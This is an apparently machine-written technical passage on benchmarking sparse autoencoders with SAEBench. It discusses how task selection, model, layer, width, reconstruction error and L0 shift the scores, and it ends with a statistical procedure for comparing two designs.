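Using fewer tasks can also change a score substantially. The SCR score of the 16,000-latent SAE at top-10 was 0.287 with all eight pairs of classes and 0.208 when Chanin used only the four pairs of professions. If all eight pairs count equally, the four pairs of product categories must average about 0.37. A shift like this doesn't affect the ranking if it is the same for every SAE, but it would if one SAE were better on biographies and another on reviews. The shift also makes any comparison between a full run and a reduced one meaningless.

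The autointerp score fell from 0.820 to 0.790 in the same reduced runs, which is harder to explain. The only change Chanin lists for this test is sampling 200 latents instead of 1,000, and a smaller random sample should make the average noisier without lowering it. The drop is about as large as the spread between the four architectures in the 2026 scores.

### Which model and layer

Karvonen and colleagues found that the Matryoshka SAE had a clear lead on SCR with Gemma-2-2B but not with Pythia-160M. Results for TPP, sparse probing and absorption also looked substantially different on Pythia-160M, and only the reconstruction trends were the same. The researchers suggest that the smaller model represents spelling, professions and demographics too weakly for the tests to work.

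That is plausible, but there are other differences. Pythia-160M's activation vector has 768 dimensions, so an SAE with 65,000 latents has 85 latents per dimension, compared with 28 on Gemma-2-2B. The SCR probe may also learn a different mixture of signals, as it did on Pythia-70M. A design's results on one model are therefore weak evidence of its rank on another, even if it leads by a large margin.

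Width also affects the results within Gemma-2-2B. On the suite's project page, Karvonen and colleagues say that the Matryoshka SAE's advantages are clearest at 65,000 latents and may shrink or disappear in smaller SAEs. In the 2026 scores, however, its SCR lead was still about 0.1 at 16,000 latents.

Some tests cannot rank SAEs at certain layers. Unlearning scores, for example, were near zero at every width at layer 19 of Gemma-2-2B and layer 31 of Gemma-2-9B. Sparse probing scores rise in later layers, and the best width also changes. In the December 2024 results, wider SAEs were consistently worse on this test at layer 5, but results at later layers were mixed. The best L0 for sparse probing also varied considerably between layers. A new design that scores best at layer 12 should be tested at another layer before anyone calls it a general improvement.

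### What happens to the reconstruction error

SCR and TPP add the reconstruction error back after an edit, but RAVEL does not. Karvonen and colleagues left it out of RAVEL because adding it back lowered the Cause score and often lowered the average of Cause and Isolation by about 0.02. One likely reason is that the error contains some evidence for "France" that the SAE missed, and this evidence survives the edit when the error is added back.

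A difference of 0.02 is nearly as large as the Matryoshka SAE's RAVEL lead over BatchTopK in the 2026 scores. The order would stay the same if every SAE's score fell by the same amount, but SAEs that reconstruct less accurately have larger errors. Restoring the error would leave more of the original evidence in place for these SAEs, but it would also prevent their poor reconstructions from damaging the model's answers. It isn't clear which effect would be larger.

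Restoring the error could also raise the score of a broken SAE. Chanin's SAE with a shuffled decoder scored 0.29 on RAVEL. With the error restored, the mask could learn to copy nothing, which would leave the original activation intact and score about 0.5. RAVEL would then be worse at detecting bad reconstruction, and its scores would depend more on whether the latents separate attributes.

### How often the true features fire

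Synthetic data have their own settings, which can't be copied from real language models because the values there are unknown. Chanin repeated the synthetic tests on three variants of the standard model. The table gives each score's rank correlation with MCC among trained SAEs.

| Synthetic model | Trained SAEs | SCR, top-10 | Sparse probing, k = 16 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Standard | 35 | +0.65 | +0.49 |
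| Feature strengths vary 2.5 times as much | 5 | +0.90 | +0.90 |
| Features fire half as often | 5 | +0.30 | 0.00 |
| Features fire 1.5 times as often | 5 | −0.10 | +1.00 |

Chanin treats the swing in SCR's correlation from +0.90 to −0.10 as evidence against it, arguing that the swing is too large to come from the random choice of tasks. But using only five SAEs also adds a lot of noise. By a rough calculation, if SCR's true correlation were 0.65 on every model, a random panel of five SAEs would give −0.10 or lower about one time in ten, so one such result among three panels is not surprising.

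Sparse probing varies just as widely, from 0 to 1. Chanin attributes the 0 to an irregular relation between L0 and MCC on that variant rather than to a fault in the test. That may be right, but five SAEs are too few to justify faulting SCR and not sparse probing. The stronger evidence against SCR is still its poor score for the perfect oracle.

The variants also complicate the standard model's result for TPP. Across all the SAEs tested, including the deliberately broken ones and the oracle, TPP's correlation with MCC at top-10 was only 0.18 on the standard model but 0.65 to 0.77 on the variants. The higher correlations do not show that TPP is reliable, because broken SAEs are easy to rank last and make up a much larger share of the variants' small panels. They do suggest that TPP performs worst on the standard model.

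Sparse probing has a problem with its negative control, the features that the SAE should not have learned. Scores on these features had a low correlation with MCC on the standard model, but the correlations were 0.67 and 0.73 on two of the variants. Chanin attributes this to probes detecting a missing feature through latents for other features that tend to fire with it. If real features behave this way, an SAE may score well on sparse probing for concepts that have no latent of their own.

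### What the comparison holds equal

SAEBench trains every SAE on the same number of tokens, so wider SAEs use more compute. Comparing SAEs at equal compute instead can change which one ranks best. A Switch SAE divides its latents among several smaller SAEs and uses only one of them for each activation. In *Efficient Dictionary Learning with Switch Sparse Autoencoders* (2024), Switch SAEs reconstruct better than TopK SAEs at equal compute per activation, but consistently worse at equal width.

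Both results can be true because the Switch SAE can have more latents for the same compute. Gao and colleagues argue that it is unfair to compare reconstruction error between SAEs with different numbers of latents, since more latents make a low error easier to reach. Someone with a fixed compute budget may still reasonably prefer the Switch SAE, but a comparison at equal width is more informative about whether its latents are better.

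The number of training tokens is also a setting, and more tokens do not always produce better scores. *Diminishing Returns of Data in Sparse Autoencoders* found that more data did not steadily improve results on SCR, RAVEL or unlearning. Absorption increases with training time, so a new SAE trained briefly can look better than a public one trained for much longer. Karvonen and colleagues gave a similar warning about comparing their own SAEs with Gemma Scope.

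Comparing SAEs at a single L0 is also risky, because in the 2026 scores their rankings on both RAVEL and unlearning changed between L0 values of 80 and 160.

Chanin and Garriga-Alonso (2025), in *Sparse but Wrong*, argue that L0 has a correct value. An SAE mixes correlated features to improve its reconstruction if its L0 is too low, and finds other solutions that also mix features if its L0 is too high. They conclude that most commonly used SAEs have an L0 that is too low. If they are right, comparing designs at one popular L0 may only show which performs better at a bad setting. Testing each design at several L0 values can show whether one has a higher peak score or only peaks at a different L0.

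### A procedure for comparing two SAEs

Suppose someone has modified BatchTopK and wants to know whether the change helps. The following procedure avoids most of these problems:

1. Choose the main score and its settings before training anything. Sae-probes at k = 1 is a sensible choice because it has little reseed noise and detected differences between the similar Matryoshka variants.
2. Train both designs at the same width and on the same tokens, at L0 values of 40, 80 and 160. Use three training seeds for each, which makes 18 SAEs.
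3. Score each SAE once, with a different test seed for each training seed, so that the spread includes both kinds of noise. Keep the batch size and software versions fixed. SAE Bench maintains a version of its code with pinned dependencies that can be used for this.
4. At each L0, average the three scores for each design. If $s$ is the standard deviation of the runs, pooled over the two designs, the averages need to differ by more than $2.27s$.
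5. Repeat any apparent win at k = 5 and on a second layer. Include an SAE with a random encoder to see how much of the score depends on training.
6. Run absorption, autointerp and the RAVEL average as secondary tests. If SCR or TPP is included, give the results for every top-N from 5 to 500.

Here is an example with invented scores, in which $s$ is 0.003 and the threshold is therefore about 0.007:

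| L0 | New design | BatchTopK | Difference |
|---|---|---|---|
| 40 | 0.752 | 0.741 | +0.011 |
| 80 | 0.773 | 0.764 | +0.009 |
| 160 | 0.776 | 0.778 | −0.002 |

The new design is better than BatchTopK at an L0 of 40 and 80, but the test can't distinguish them at 160. Reporting only the average gain of 0.006 would hide this. BatchTopK also has the highest score in the table, so the change may mainly help SAEs that are sparser than they should be. Training at an L0 of 240 or more would show whether either curve has reached its peak.

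Choosing the main score in advance matters because the threshold allows a false positive in 5% of comparisons between equally good designs. Four scores at three L0 values make 12 comparisons. If these were independent, two equally good designs would have a 46% chance of at least one "significant" difference.

Running time depends mostly on the choice of tests. At SAEBench's published speeds for SAEs with 16,000 latents, running sae-probes on all 18 SAEs would take under three hours on one consumer graphics card, even with the setup repeated for each seed. RAVEL would take almost 16 hours, so it makes sense to run it only after the new design has passed sae-probes.
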